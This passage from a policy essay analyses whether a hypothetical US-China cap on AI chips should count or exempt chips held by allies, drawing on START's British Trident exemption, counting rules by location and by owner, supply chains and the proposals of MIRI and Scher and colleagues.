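A hypothetical case, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, can test the choice between these ways of counting. A state has accepted a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents and holds 9.5 million. It moves 1.5 million of them to an ally that has no cap and, for simplicity, no chips of its own.

If the cap counts chips by location, the state now has only 8 million. It can buy another 2 million and return to its limit:

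10 million at home + 1.5 million in the allied country = 11.5 million

The two countries together hold 15% more than the cap, although neither has broken a rule. Under START's counting rules, Britain's planned force equalled only about 10% of the ceiling on missile warheads.

| Rule | Counted after the attempted move | Room for new chips | Most the pair can then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by location, no transfer ban | 8.0 million | 2.0 million | 11.5 million |
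| Flat ban on moving chips to the ally | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 10.0 million |
| Ban with an uncapped exemption for the ally | 8.0 million | 2.0 million | 11.5 million |
| Ban with an exemption capped at 0.5 million | 9.0 million | 1.0 million | 10.5 million |
| Count by owner, ownership unchanged | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 10.0 million |

A flat ban blocks the move, so the pair stays at 9.5 million until the state buys more. An uncapped exemption cancels the ban and lets the state repeat the move. After three more shipments of the same size, the pair would hold 16 million, and only the supply of chips and electricity would limit further growth.

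An exemption capped at 0.5 million limits the excess to 5%. This option departs most clearly from START, which set no maximum for Britain. The cap would have to apply to the total the ally has received, because a yearly allowance of 0.5 million would add up to 1.5 million after three years.

Counting chips by owner leaves the total at 9.5 million even after the chips have moved. The state could buy at most another 0.5 million. This seems the neatest solution for a company with data centres in several countries, since it could put its chips wherever electricity was cheap without changing the count.

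However, the state could get around owner-based counting by selling the 1.5 million chips to a company in the allied country and immediately renting them back. Its count would fall to 8 million, so it could buy 2 million more and have the use of 11.5 million. Negotiators could count chips under long rental contracts as the customer's own, but they would then need access to private contracts as well as data centres.

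### Why allied data centres are not like the British force

START's exemption was tolerable partly because it applied to one recipient with four planned submarines. The United States has many allies that could host AI chips. If each of the 18 countries in the diffusion rule's trusted group had an exemption of 0.5 million, the hypothetical cap would allow:

10 million + (18 × 0.5 million) = 19 million

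An exemption that looked small for one ally would nearly double the total if each ally had its own. Negotiators could avoid this by setting one allowance for all the allies to share, but the allies would then have to agree how to divide it.

An exception for a single country could also be much larger than Britain's. Scher and colleagues treat sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as the largest data centres. Fifteen sites of that size would hold the 1.5 million chips in the example. Such sites are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, so the rival power would probably know about them, but an exemption would make them lawful.

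An exemption for cooperation that existed on the day of signature would be hard to apply if nobody knew what existed that day. In 1991 Moscow knew how many submarines Britain planned and how many missile tubes each would have. There is no public register of AI chips by country, and Scher and colleagues would allow governments 120 days to find and declare their large clusters.

Chips are also much harder to track than missiles. MIRI's draft would require serial numbers where they exist, as New START did for missiles, but 1.5 million chips is more than 23,000 for every launch tube in Britain's planned fleet. Chips have many possible buyers, while a missile is useless to almost anyone without a suitable submarine and depot. In November 2026 Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third such order that year, according to Business Today's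 *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

Losing even 1% of the 1.5 million chips could matter, because a thief could then have 15,000 of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest their draft would permit. At the same efficiency, 15,000 would take less than a day. This is a worst case, because the thief would have to bring all the chips together, connect them and power them without attracting attention.

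Another difference is that a missile can serve for decades, while AI chips usually last only a few years. Because missiles last so long, lawyers could leave open whether START's exemption would cover a successor to Trident II. An exemption that covered only the chips an ally had when the cap was signed would soon be of little use. If it also covered replacements, the ally could exchange each chip for one several times faster, unless the exemption set a limit in H100-equivalents.

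As software improves, the hardware allowed under an exemption can do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an exemption of 0.5 million H100-equivalents would after two years allow the same AI ability as 4.5 million did at the start. The hardware allowed under the cap would improve by the same factor, so the ally's relative share would not change. But if the purpose was to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability, both the cap and the exemption would have to fall. MIRI's draft allows its technical body to lower the limits and restricts research that would make training more efficient.

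### Allies that make the chips

The United States supplied Trident to Britain, and Britain could not supply it to anyone else without American help. AI chips, by contrast, depend on companies in several countries. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Both depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that the chips need.

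START's ban applied to transfers by the two parties. If a compute cap bound only the United States and China, a ban copied from START would not stop a Taiwanese factory from sending chips directly to a Japanese data centre. The chips would never enter the American count, so the United States would not have transferred them. Washington might influence the sale through its export controls, which cover some foreign products made with American technology. But a Chinese negotiator would probably not accept an American regulation as a substitute for a treaty obligation, particularly after Washington dropped the diffusion rule.

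The proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement names Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as countries whose cooperation export controls require. These countries would have much more bargaining power than Britain had in the 1980s, when it wanted a missile that only the United States would sell it. The Netherlands, for example, could ask for a larger allowance in return for controlling ASML's exports.

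Taiwan also creates a problem of wording. Beijing considers it part of China and would probably refuse to sign a clause that treated it as a "third State". "Third party" would be easier to accept. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear safeguards, under which Taiwan considers itself bound by the NPT and accepts inspections without being a member. That would bring Taiwan's factories under supervision, but it would not settle whose cap applied to the island's data centres. Under its own legal position, Beijing would have to count them as Chinese.

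Some of the allies have begun to coordinate. In November 2026 the members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, promised to strengthen safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology. The same cooperation could help enforce a compute cap, but Beijing is unlikely to see the initiative as a neutral inspector because it exists largely to reduce dependence on China.

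### The case for exempting allies

The best practical argument for an exemption is that the United States might not sign without one. It took the same position on Britain in the START talks. A compute cap that stopped chip sales to Britain, Japan and South Korea would disrupt commerce as well as defence. Those countries use AI chips in hospitals, banks and laboratories, whereas Trident missiles have only a military use.

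An exemption would also let the two largest AI powers begin limiting computing power without waiting for other countries. Adding an ally with only a few thousand chips to the treaty would require long negotiations for almost no benefit. The treaty could instead exempt all countries whose computing power is below a set threshold, which would be fairer than naming favoured allies and would give China's partners the same treatment.

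The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would also have less reason to help enforce a cap that cut off their own supply. MIRI's draft uses the same incentive differently, offering members access to chips in return for inspections.

### The case for counting them

The first argument for counting chips in allied countries is that an exemption for them would be more tempting to exploit than the one for British Trident. When the United States sold missiles to Britain, it gave up the decision to fire them. An American company that moves chips to its own data centre in an allied country gives up very little, because it can go on using them as before.

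An exemption might also redirect investment. Companies that wanted to exceed the cap would build in the exempt countries, which would welcome the business. In a crisis, though, those countries might be less happy to host the data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

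China would want something in return for such an exemption. The Soviet Union gained nothing from START's, which covered only arrangements that existed at signature. In September 2026 Xi proposed a Chinese-led open-source AI network for developing economies. If he expected such partnerships to grow, he would have good reason to reject a clause that protected only existing ones. A wider clause could exempt both countries' partners, and the cap on computing power would then have little effect.

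If allied chips counted toward the American limit, the United States would have to restrain its own companies whenever Japan built a data centre, and Japan would have to disclose its holdings under a treaty it had not signed. Russia's demand to count British and French warheads toward the American total faces the same objections. Separate caps would be simpler, but each ally would then have to negotiate and join the treaty.

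How much an exemption matters depends mostly on the cap's purpose. If the United States and China wanted only to keep a rough balance between themselves, an exempt ally with 3% or 5% of the total would be tolerable, as the British force was. Each side could also warn, as Moscow did in 1991, that it might leave the agreement if the exception grew too large.

Scher and colleagues have a different purpose. They believe that superintelligence could kill everyone no matter who builds it, so for them a single exempt data centre large enough to build it would defeat the agreement. On that view, an ally's chips are as dangerous as a rival's. This probably explains why their rules on transfers draw on the NPT, which was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading at all, rather than on START.
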